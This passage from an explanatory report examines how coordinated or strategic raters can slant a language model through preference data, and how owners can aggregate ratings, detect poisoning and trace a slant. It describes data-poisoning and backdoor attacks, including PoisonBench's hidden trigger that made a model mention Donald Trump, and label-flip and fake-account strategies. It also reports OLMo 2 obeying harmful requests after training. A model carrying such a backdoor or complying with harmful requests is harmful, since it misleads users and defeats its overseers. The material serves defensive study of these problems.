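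For contested ratings, the owner should compare a result's tolerance with the smallest group that the checks can reliably find. The owner can measure that size by adding simulated groups to a copy of the data, including groups whose members sometimes depart from the plan. Suppose the checks reliably find groups of 20 or more, and each person may give five ratings on rents. An undetected group of 19 could add 95 ratings, enough to overturn the lead of 80. With a limit of four ratings each, the group could add only 76, too few to overturn it. With a limit of one, it could add 19, which is also within the stricter tolerance of 31.

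## Combining ratings so that slanted ones count for less

If a coordinated group is too small for the checks to find, its ratings stay in the dataset, but the owner can reduce their effect by changing how the programme combines ratings. Ordinary reward-model training pools all the ratings. This ranks answers by Borda count and gives some raters a reason to misreport. Other methods take a median, charge raters for their influence, discard risky ratings or give some raters less weight.

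### Averages and medians

Suppose twelve raters score an answer from 0 to 10. Nine give it 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and the other three believe it deserves 4. If everyone is honest, the average is 5.83. If the three enter 0 instead, the average falls to 4.83. The median, or middle score, is 6 either way, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and 4 and 0 are both below it.

Conitzer and colleagues point out that the median is strategyproof here, meaning that raters gain nothing by misreporting their scores, as long as each rater only wants to bring the median closer to the score they believe in. If the median is 6, a rater who thinks the answer deserves 4 already pulls it down as far as one rating can by entering 4. They could change the median only by entering a score above 6, which would move it away from 4.

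Extra accounts are a different matter. The table shows what happens when fake accounts that all enter 0 join the nine original raters.

| Fake accounts | Average | Median |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6.44 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.83 | 6 |
| 8 | 3.41 | 5 |
| 9 | 3.22 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 0 |

The median limits the effect of extreme ratings but doesn't protect against a majority of fake accounts. Eight fake accounts move it by one point, but ten outnumber the honest raters, so whoever controls them can set the median to any rating they like. At that point, even the average is closer to what the honest raters think.

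The median also stops being strategyproof if raters care about which of two answers wins. Suppose a rater thinks answer A deserves 8 and answer B deserves 7. Two other raters give A 5 and 6, and give B 4 and 8. If the first rater scores honestly, A's median is 6 and B's is 7, so B wins. If the first rater gives B a 0 instead, B's median falls to 4 and A wins. A reward model learns from differences between answers, so raters who want to influence it will often care about which answer wins.

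Most programmes ask raters to choose between two answers instead of scoring them. The median of these choices is the majority's choice, which hides whether the majority was 51% or 95%. This loss can matter, since Ali and colleagues found that training on majority verdicts reduced toxicity less than training on every rater's judgement. If each pair gets only one rating, there are no others to combine it with.

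### How one rater can take over

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one strategic rater can ruin a model trained with a method that Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024. The method maximises the group's total estimated satisfaction. The following numbers fit the example in the proof.

Nine raters care only about accuracy, and a tenth rater cares only about whether the answer names a certain brand. Each gives that one concern a weight of 1. Nobody cares about layout. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 for naming the brand and 0.995 for layout. If everyone is honest, A gives the group a total satisfaction of 8.91 and B gives it 0.1.

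Now suppose the tenth rater pretends to care only about layout, with a weight of 9, the most the method allows. B's apparent total rises to 8.955, so B beats A. The tenth rater gets the brand mention, and the group gets about a ninetieth of the satisfaction it could have had.

Raters don't have to state their weights, because the method infers them from their choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater with a weight of 1 picks an answer whose layout is one point better 73% of the time. A rater with a weight of 9 picks it almost every time. A rater can therefore appear to care intensely about layout just by always choosing the answer with the better layout.

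A lower cap on weights would have let answer A win. With a cap of 1, B could have scored only 0.995. But a cap doesn't stop every such trick. In a simpler example from the same paper, one rater cares only about warmth and another only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while B scores 0.75 for warmth and 0 for accuracy, so A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like warmth, B wins and the first rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This works even if the first rater scales down their claimed preferences to match the overall strength of their honest ones.

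### The price of a strategyproof rule

The obvious remedy is a strategyproof rule, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite studied rules that turn voters' rankings into a single winner. They showed that if at least three options can win, and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule is dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

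With only two options, a voter gains nothing by voting for the one they like less. A rule could therefore be strategyproof by always choosing between the same two options and ignoring all others, however popular.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to ratings by treating each possible answer as an option in an election. Suppose one of ten raters is a dictator, whose favourite answer always wins. That answer is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the other nine. The nine share a different favourite, which is worth 1 to each of them and almost 1 to the dictator. The dictator's choice gives the group a total of about 1, while the other answer would have given it nearly 10. A rule that always chooses between two fixed answers can do just as badly, because the raters may like neither.

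Choosing the dictator at random doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten would be nearly as happy with the same compromise. A random rater's favourite is never the compromise, so the group again gets about 1 out of 10. RLHF can have the same problem, because Wojtowicz and colleagues show that under some conditions it can work like choosing a rater at random.

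With k raters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model. This worst case depends on raters wanting very different things. If nine out of ten raters roughly agree, a randomly chosen rater will usually make a choice that suits most of them. On contested questions, however, the owner should expect disagreement.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid part of this cost by adding assumptions about raters and models. Their method has four steps:

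1. Estimate separately, from each rater's own choices, how much weight that rater gives to each feature of an answer.
2. Work out a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
4. Judge every candidate model by the lowest score that is consistent with the margins of error, and choose the one that does best.

The main assumption is that the model can have more or less of any feature without changing the others. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight, and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. If a rater wants more warmth but the median weight on warmth is negative, exaggerating doesn't help, because their weight is already above the median and raising it further doesn't move the median. If the median is positive, the model already has as much warmth as possible.

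With perfect knowledge of the weights, honesty would therefore be every rater's best policy. In practice the method has to estimate them, and an error can move the median across zero, which leaves a small incentive to misreport. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this incentive shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features and n is the number of ratings from each person. Four times as many ratings per person would halve it. The proof also requires each rater's comparisons to cover the full range of ways the model could behave, because a false report might push it anywhere in that range.

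If we leave out constants, logarithms and this question of coverage, the gap between the resulting model and the best possible one is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first part falls as the number of raters, k, grows, but the second rises. A programme that goes from 40 raters to 400 would need 100 times as many ratings from each to keep the second part the same. The method would therefore suit a small team that rates for months much better than a large crowd. Even with only 100 features, the few dozen ratings that a typical NVIDIA rater gave would be too few for the guarantee to be meaningful.

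The first part also assumes that with many raters the median will be close to the average, which is true only if their weights are spread fairly evenly around the average. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the other 30 give it 1. The average is 0.23, so the group would gain overall from more of the feature. But the median is −0.1, so the method removes it, and adding more raters with the same mix of views makes no difference. The students in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, who badly needed to hear about Pell Grants, would lose out under this method, as they do under ordinary RLHF.

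The guarantee covers only a rater who misreports alone, which is a more serious gap for our purposes. Suppose three raters give the following weights to two features, and the median weight for each feature decides whether the model's answers include it.

| Rater | Mentions animal welfare | Mentions public transport |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana | 2 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 2 |
| Cleo | −3 | −3 |

Both medians are −1, so the model avoids both subjects. Neither Ana nor Ben can gain by misreporting alone. But if each pretends to want the other's subject too, both medians become positive and the model mentions both subjects. If a feature counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, Ana's and Ben's satisfaction each rises from −1 to 1, while Cleo's falls from 6 to −6. So a strategyproof method can still reward two people for coordinating.

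The main part of the paper contains proofs but no experiments, so we don't know how the method would perform on a real language model.

### Charging raters for their influence

Payments can make honest rating worthwhile when the voting rule alone can't. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, ask raters to divide 100% between the possible answers instead of picking one. They start with a rule designed to protect dissenters, which takes the lowest share that any rater gives each answer and rescales those shares to add up to 100%.

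One rater thinks the split should be 60 to 40 in favour of answer A, and everyone else thinks it should be 20 to 80. The lowest shares are 20% for A and 40% for B, which the rule scales up to one third and two thirds. If the dissenter claims to favour A by about 87 to 13, the lowest share for B falls to about 13%, and the result is the 60 to 40 split the dissenter wanted, however many people disagree.

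Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge each rater for the harm that their report does to the others. It adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a standard design from the theory of auctions. The charge for rater i is

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, A) - \min_{p} \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p)$$

P_j is what rater j reports, A is the combined result, and d measures how far apart two opinions are. The first sum is how dissatisfied the raters other than i are with the actual result, and the second is the least dissatisfied they could have been if rater i had not taken part.

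Suppose two raters think answer A should get a share of 0.2 and a third thinks it should get 0.6. If d is the squared difference, the combined result is the average of the three shares.

| The third rater reports | Combined result | Dissatisfaction | Charge | Total cost to the rater |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

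Exaggerating brings the result closer to what the third rater wants, but the extra charge outweighs the gain. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is always a rater's best choice under this scheme and that the combined result satisfies the raters as much as possible overall.

The proof assumes that everyone trades satisfaction for money at the same rate. If the third rater cared five times as much about the result, claiming 1.0 would be worth the charge. People who join a campaign are likely to care more than most, and someone else may be paying the charge for them.

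The scheme is also vulnerable to raters who coordinate. Suppose two raters believe the right rating is 0.2, and two friends believe it is 0.6. Each friend's total cost is 0.053 if all four raters are honest, but drops to 0.040 if the friends agree to report 0.8. Each friend's false report overstates how much they like a high result, which reduces the other's charge.

Collecting the money is also a problem. Raters expect to be paid, and few would take a job that might charge them for disagreeing with their colleagues. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that a large AI company could build it into personalised payments. Their experiments, which used summaries of Reddit posts, tested other parts of the paper but not the charge. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several other payment schemes, including one from 2024 by Sun and colleagues, and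 consider such schemes often impractical.

A developer could instead train a neural network to find a payment rule under which raters seem to earn the most by being honest. An and Du review such work on auctions. Each training step searches for the most profitable lie under the current rule, then adjusts the rule to make that lie less profitable. If the search misses the best lies, the rule seems to reward honesty during training but fails when someone searches harder. A developer considering such a rule should have people who didn't design it try to beat it.

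### Training that tolerates false ratings

It is also possible to leave raters' incentives alone and assume that some of the ratings are wrong. Much of this work treats the errors as random. If each rating has a 10% chance of being the wrong way round, a true 60% majority will appear as one of 58%. A developer who knows the error rate, ε, can recover the true share p from the observed share q:

$$p = \frac{q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

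Random errors make majorities look smaller, so the correction enlarges them. If a coordinated group created the majority, this makes the distortion worse. In the rent-cap example, correcting for 10% random errors would raise the group's false majority from 60% to 62.5%.

Deliberate changes need a different approach. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, published in October 2026, doesn't try to find the false ratings. It asks how much damage each rating could do if it were false. In a simplified form of DPO with fixed features, reversing a rating changes its effect on training by

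$$s = \beta \, \lVert \psi(y_1) - \psi(y_2) \rVert$$

where ψ lists the features of an answer. The number s is larger the more the two answers differ, and it is the same whichever answer won, so an attacker who can only reverse ratings can't disguise it. The developer guesses the largest number of false ratings there might be, K, and removes the K comparisons with the highest s. A softer version keeps them all but gives those at the top of the list very little weight.

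The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons from a dataset of Reddit users' preferences, with 30% of the ratings reversed. They measured how far each trained model was from one trained on the original ratings, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker reversed the ratings with the highest s, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for full removal.

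An attacker with a particular goal was much harder to stop. The most useful defence against such an attacker was a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. The distance was 0.130 with that penalty alone, and also removing the riskiest comparisons reduced it by only 9%, to 0.118.

A major drawback is that the method discarded 48,000 comparisons, many of them probably honest, to get these results. In further tests on three datasets, the versions with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO when attackers had reversed 20% to 30% of the ratings. When attackers reversed fewer ratings, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee also fails if the developer's guess at K is too low. It covers only the simplified form of DPO, and the researchers have run only preliminary tests on small models of other kinds.

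This defence is poorly suited to a slant on one subject. The 200 coordinated ratings on rent caps are 0.2% of the dataset, far below the levels at which the method helped. If the developer set K at 200, the method would remove the 200 comparisons whose answers differ most, on any subject, and might not remove any about rent caps. If K were much higher, it might well remove many comparisons in which the answers take opposite sides. Models learn about contested values from those comparisons, so removing them would reduce the influence of every honest rater along with the slant.

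### Limits and weights

Limiting how many ratings one person may give on a subject is simple and doesn't require the owner to know who is lying. In the rent-cap example, lowering the limit from five to one raises the number of people or accounts a group needs from 40 to 200. The limit loses most of its effect if accounts are easy to get.

Giving some ratings more weight than others allows finer adjustments. Conitzer and colleagues note that elections normally treat all voters alike, but a rating programme isn't an election, and they suggest possible reasons for unequal weights. Some raters have more experience, and some influence one another, so their ratings aren't fully independent.

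Statisticians have a standard way to allow for shared influence. If n raters' judgements have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. Fifty members of a charity with a correlation of 0.1 would count as about 8.5 people. An owner could use this to discount a known group without accusing its members of anything. The discount would fall equally on honest people who happen to think alike, though, so it is easier to defend for raters who share an employer or a voting guide than for those who share a religion.

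Owners may also weight raters by their past accuracy. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Hao and Duan adjust raters' weights over time to find the most accurate rater and encourage honesty. This makes sense for questions with a checkable answer, but on abortion, where there is none, it would in practice reward raters for agreeing with whoever sets the standard.

Weights are well suited to correcting for a group that is honest but over-represented. In the charity example, giving each of the 50 members a weight of about 0.1 restores the group's proper share, as long as nobody else in the pool holds their view.

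Conitzer and colleagues propose a more elaborate version. The developer first trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would score an answer. The developer then creates a large set of imaginary raters whose characteristics match the population's, predicts their scores, and combines those. A group that supplied too many of the real ratings would make up only its share of the population among the imaginary raters.

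Both methods work only for characteristics that the owner records. Census categories don't show who belongs to an animal charity. If the charity's members supplied most of the ratings from young women in one region, the imaginary young women from that region would share the members' views.

Weights can even help a group whose members lie about who they are. Suppose people over 75 are 6% of the population but only 10 of a programme's 1,000 raters. To give them 6% of the total weight, the owner counts each of them about six times. If a group then adds ten fake accounts that claim to be over 75, it will control half of that weight, about as much as 30 ordinary raters. The owner can reduce this risk by capping how much any one rater counts, but this leaves older people under-represented.

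### Rewarding agreement between opponents

The last approach gives the most credit to answers that please people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only after it gets support from people who have tended to disagree in their earlier ratings.

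At the core of the published algorithm is a formula that predicts how rater u will rate note n:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is a baseline and i_u is how generous the rater usually is. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the algorithm works out from past ratings, so nobody has to declare their politics. If a note appeals to one camp, the product f_u f_n accounts for that camp's support. The note's appeal across camps is i_n, which X uses to decide whether to show the note.

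Suppose a pool of people rating AI answers has 80 raters in one camp and 20 in another. Answer A pleases 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one, while answer B pleases 70% of each. By simple average, A wins by 74% to 70%. If the two camps are equally far from the middle of the scale, i_n ranks the answers by the midpoint between the camps' approval rates, regardless of how many raters each camp has. B then wins by 70% to 50%.

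However, the small camp becomes an easy target. A's supporters could create accounts that rate like members of the small camp, then approve A and reject B when these answers come up for a vote. Seven such accounts are enough to put A ahead, compared with more than 80 if they imitated the large camp. The accounts first need a convincing record of other ratings, which takes work, but a patient group could build one. A few people can also block an answer by infiltrating the smaller camp. These figures come from a simplified version of the formula, and X's live system has further safeguards.

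Similar problems affect methods that train a model to please the least satisfied rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one of them, MaxMin-RLHF, is not strategyproof. Park and colleagues give a formula that covers the range between a plain average and the lowest score:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

N is the number of raters and r_i is the score that rater i gives. As α approaches 0, the result approaches the average, and as α becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest score. Rules that protect unhappy raters more also give raters more reason to exaggerate their unhappiness. Suppose nine raters give an answer 1 and a tenth gives it −3. If the tenth exaggerates and gives it −6, the average falls by 0.3, while the combined score with α at −1 falls by almost 2.9.

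Training with such a rule requires raters who have rated enough of the same answers to be placed on a scale, and many programmes lack them. The model will also learn to prefer balanced answers to contested questions. If supporters and opponents of rent caps each reject the other side's answers, for example, neither side's answer will score well. The model's owner may want this balance on political questions, but it is a poor result for a factual question on which one camp is wrong.

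### Choosing a method

None of these rules can distinguish a sincere majority from an organised one. They are most useful when the owner knows which problem to expect. Some can be combined, for example by limiting the number of ratings per person and also weighting known groups.

| Problem | Method to try | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals exaggerate their scores | Median of several raters' scores | Raters who want one answer to beat another can still gain |
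| Random mistakes | Several ratings per pair, or training that corrects for a known error rate | Strengthens a slant if the errors are not random |
| Deliberately reversed ratings across much of the dataset | Removing or down-weighting the comparisons that could do most damage | Discards honest ratings and does little against a small attack on one subject |
| Fake accounts | Limits per person, backed by repeated identity checks or random invitation | Fails if accounts are easy to buy; medians and payments don't help |
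| An honest but over-represented group | Weights that restore its share of the population, or credit for agreement between camps | Needs accurate information about raters, and false members of a small group gain influence |
| Raters who agree on a plan | More ratings on the subject from people chosen at random | Costs money, and the owner must know which subjects to protect |

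## Checking the trained model for a slant

Some coordinated ratings will get past every check and every method of combining ratings, so the owner also has to examine the model. The owner can ask it about contested subjects before and after training. If its answers have changed, the next step is to find out which ratings caused the change.

### Why general benchmarks miss a narrow slant

Developers usually test a new model on questions with right answers, and a model can change its stance on rent caps without getting any of those questions wrong. Bhatia and colleagues ran four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning on the models whose stances had shifted and found no loss of ability. General scores hardly changed in *LLM Hypnosis* either.

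A slant can also appear only under a particular condition. In one test, *PoisonBench* altered 3% of a preference dataset to favour answers that mentioned Donald Trump when the prompt ended with a certain everyday question. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters trained on this data mentioned him 96 percentage points more often when the question was there. Without the question, the rate stayed within 1.4 points of normal, so an owner who never typed it would not have noticed the slant. This is an extreme result, as the attack barely worked on the 13-billion-parameter version.

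### Questions before and after training

A slant on a subject is easier to look for, because the owner can ask the model about that subject. Bhatia and colleagues' 550 questions could serve as a template for such a test. The questions come from real PRISM conversations, with 50 on each topic, and the researchers collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o judged the answers, and two of the researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 92%.

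Even 250 answers are a small sample for one topic. If each answer were equally likely to support or oppose rent caps, chance alone could make two identical models differ by up to about 9 percentage points. Detecting a shift of 3 points would take about 2,100 answers from each version.

The questions should also go beyond those that people rated. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from only one group's to only the other's. When the models answered without reasoning first, they favoured the group with the larger share of the mixture more heavily than the training data did. They also moved towards that group on questions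 that the training hadn't covered, though by less. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration, so an owner should test a model in the mode that its users will get.

### A published test and its faults

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test, which anyone can download, of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for similar help from opposing political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether a model's two answers are equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, two Claude models scored 94% and 95%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

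A slant on one subject would barely show in the overall score. The test covers 150 topics, so a model that became completely one-sided about rent caps would lose only about 0.7 points, and Anthropic treats gaps of one to three points as very small. An owner should therefore compare results topic by topic, and add many more questions on the subjects most at risk, since the test has only about nine pairs per topic.

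Anthropic acknowledges that the test mostly covers American politics, scores single answers instead of whole conversations, and might give different results with another grader. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, while human graders agreed on 85% in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

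Graders that agree with one another can still be biased. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judging models that agreed closely, yet they scored a deliberately balanced answer as off-centre.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise company tests for looking only at the American left and right, using no human ratings and leaving terms such as "bias" loosely defined. They asked 7,434 Americans for their own positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate AI answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts. An answer counts as neutral if people on both sides approve of it about equally, and as much as possible. The usual answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models got more approval on average from the liberal side, although Claude and Gemini had scored well on Anthropic's test. The two tests used different versions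 of the models and also measure different things. A model can help both sides equally when they ask for an essay and still lean one way when answering an open question.

An owner could use the same method to compare a model before and after training. The participants would have to come from outside the rating programme, or the group that slanted the ratings could also slant the check.

Multiple-choice questionnaires are cheaper, but their format affects the answers. *GYROval* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether forcing a choice makes a model's leanings look stronger or weaker, and that answers which seem consistent on a questionnaire become less so on everyday requests. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that the official versions of the Political Compass, a popular 62-statement questionnaire, may not measure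 the same thing in every language.

Many of these faults matter less when comparing a model's answers over time. A biased grader or a badly translated question should distort both sets of answers similarly, so much of the distortion cancels out. The exception is a fault that training itself changes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that models may tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and training on thumbs ratings can strengthen that tendency. A model that has become more agreeable will agree more often that cities should cap rents, even if its view of rents hasn't changed. Asking it about the opposite statement as well would reveal this, because it would agree more often with both.

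### Retraining without a group

Suppose the test shows that the model now favours rent caps, and the owner suspects a group that supplied 200 ratings. The most direct check is to retrain the reward model without those ratings and compare the scores. The gap below is the score of the answer opposing caps minus the score of the answer supporting them.

| Ratings used in training | Against caps | For caps | Score gap |
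|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 600 | 240 | 360 | −0.41 |
| Without the group's 200 | 240 | 160 | +0.41 |
| Without 200 picked at random | about 160 | about 240 | about −0.41 |

The last row is a control. Any retraining changes the scores a little, and this row shows how much they change when the raters removed are chosen at random. If the owner repeated the random removal many times, the gap would fall between −0.52 and −0.29 about 95% of the time. A result of +0.41 is far outside that range. The owner should compare gaps rather than individual scores.

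The difference proves that the group's ratings changed the result, but it doesn't prove that the group acted in bad faith. If there had been no coordinated group, and the owner had removed the ratings of 120 sincere opponents of caps from the original 400, that would leave 120 against and 160 for, and the gap would go from +0.41 to −0.29. Removing enough people who agree with one another will always have this effect. The owner should therefore define the group by something other than its votes, such as a shared recruiter, before looking at the result.

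A small difference doesn't prove a group innocent either. If two groups had each added 200 ratings for caps, the count would be 240 to 560. Removing either group would leave 240 to 360, still a clear majority for caps, so the owner should also try removing suspected groups together.

To check for a slant with less compute, a developer that uses DPO can train a reward model on the same ratings, but the result is only a guide to what DPO would do with them.

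### Tracing a behaviour to particular ratings

Retraining works well when the owner already suspects someone. Testing each of 100,000 ratings this way would take 100,000 training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that researchers instead estimate the effect of each example with an influence function:

$$I_i = -\nabla L^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here ℓ_i is the model's error on rating i, and L is its error on a small set of trusted ratings. ∇ marks the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises an error fastest. H describes the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the parameters would move if rating i counted slightly more. A positive result means giving the rating more weight would make the model do worse on the trusted ratings.

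In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and reversed some to favour longer answers or, in a separate test, more flattering ones. The method ranked a randomly chosen reversed comparison as more harmful than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, where guessing would give 50%.

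This is useful for deciding what to inspect first, but too weak for removing ratings automatically. The researchers had reversed about 4% of the ratings to favour flattery. A detector of roughly this quality might catch 60% of the reversed ratings and also flag 30% of the others. About 92% of the ratings it flagged would then be ones the researchers had not reversed.

The method also found mistakes in the original data. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 ratings it ranked most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 picked at random.

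The method is harder to apply to contested values because someone has to choose the trusted ratings. Fifty were enough in Min, Lee and colleagues' tests. But if the owner's fifty all oppose rent caps, the method will tend to mark ratings that favour caps as harmful, including those from the 160 honest supporters.

Influence estimates can also be wrong. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites studies that found them unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that an example may score highly because of a different feature that often accompanies the one of interest. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that the estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers change the data. An owner should therefore confirm any finding by retraining the model.

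In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) looked for the training data behind an unwanted change in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers had published its 378,341 preference pairs. Before direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs, the 7-billion-parameter version obeyed almost no harmful requests that came with a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Afterward, it obeyed about 7.6% of them. They recorded the model's internal activity while it processed harmful and harmless answers, and took the difference as the direction of the unwanted change. They then calculated the difference in activity between the chosen and rejected answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely it matched that direction.

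| Change to the data before retraining | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---:|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs at random | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9% |
| Reverse the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.7% |
| Remove all pairs whose chosen answer came from four suspect sources | 1.2% |

The ranking cost about $30, and removing pairs did not lower the model's scores in mathematics or instruction-following. Reversing 30,000 pairs lowered its mathematics score by about four points. This is good evidence that an owner can trace a behaviour to preference data, but it covers only one behaviour in one family of models. Nobody has tested the method on RLHF. The researchers also had to change 8% of the dataset, whereas the rent-cap group supplied 0.2%. For a contested opinion, the top-ranked pairs would include honest ratings that favoured the same side, so the owner would still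 have to find out who gave each rating.

### Limiting how much ratings count

The owner can decide in advance not to count thumbs ratings on contested subjects, while still using them to judge whether answers are clear or polite. This requires a filter that recognises those subjects, and it will miss some conversations. If it misses 5% of the 600 ratings on rent caps, about 30 remain, and around 18 of them favour caps, the same 60% majority as before. The filter therefore helps only if the owner also collects ratings from people chosen at random. If 400 of those ratings split 240 to 160 against caps, adding the 30 missed ratings would reduce the majority against caps only from 60% to 59%.

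Filtering has drawbacks. Someone at the company has to decide what is contested, and users lose a way to report a slant the model already has. Filtering also can't fully protect political answers, since training on sports preferences changed them in Terry's experiment.

Most of the checks above depend on records. According to *PoisonBench*, model owners usually don't know the full history of their preference data. For each rating, an owner should be able to find the rater's account, how the rater was recruited, the instructions they followed, the date, the source of each answer and the training runs that used the rating. Xiao and Aranguri could remove four suspect sources only because OLMo 2's developers had recorded which model wrote each answer.

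A staged release, in which a small share of users get the new model first, limits the damage from a slant but may not reveal it. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns rent caps, a trial of 100,000 conversations will include about ten of them. User ratings from such a trial can also mislead, as they did with GPT-4o, so the owner should run the tests on contested subjects before each stage.

If a slant gets through, restoring the previous model is safer than trying to remove it with more training. Liu, Xu and colleagues gave models a preference for Democratic or Republican answers, then trained them further on various mixtures of the two. Imitation training on a roughly equal mixture restored the balance. DPO on an equal mixture left the models close to where they started, and undoing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. Some training sequences that included reinforcement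 learning couldn't restore the balance with any mixture.

Smaller models trained on the slanted models' answers also picked up the preferences, even when the training examples didn't explicitly ask for opinions. A model's owner therefore has to keep the earlier version, the data and a list of any models trained on the slanted model's answers.

### Replacing raters with AI feedback

If a developer replaces its raters with AI feedback, outside groups can't submit ratings. Anthropic has used a version of this method since early 2024, rewarding Claude for answers that fit traits its staff have written. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

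AI feedback has other advantages. Coyne cites early studies in which it performed about as well as human feedback, or better, and notes that it is much cheaper. Outsiders can also read and criticise the principles if the developer publishes them.

The main argument against using written principles is that they give a few people the influence that a crowd had before. Coyne points out that such principles are specific enough to reflect their designers' preferences. One of the traits Anthropic wrote for Claude is to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints", which is a political judgement, however moderate. The people who write the principles can also come under pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". That doesn't show the campaign changed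 Claude's principles, but a government that wants to change a model's values would find it easier to press one company than to organise thousands of raters.

The judging model also has its own leanings. Independent raters' mistakes partly cancel out, while a single judge can repeat the same mistake throughout the dataset. For example, OLMo 2's preference pairs were graded by GPT-4o. In many of the pairs behind the unwanted behaviour, which no person had rated, GPT-4o had rated the answer that obeyed a harmful request above the one that refused, even though nobody had tried to slant the data.

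No published experiment seems to compare the slant from coordinated raters with the slant from written principles and a judging model. The better choice between the two methods depends on what the developer wants from its raters. If they only apply company policy, the company already has most of the influence, and publishing the principles makes that easier to see. The developer should still try judging models from several companies and have people check a sample of the verdicts. If the raters are meant to show what the public thinks, a judging model can't replace them, because its verdicts are not evidence of anyone's opinion.

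Letting the public write the principles would restore some of the public's influence, but it would also give coordinated groups a new way to skew the model. A group of fifty people might only need to get one sentence accepted. The developer therefore needs to protect the consultation in the same way as a rating programme, starting by inviting participants at random.
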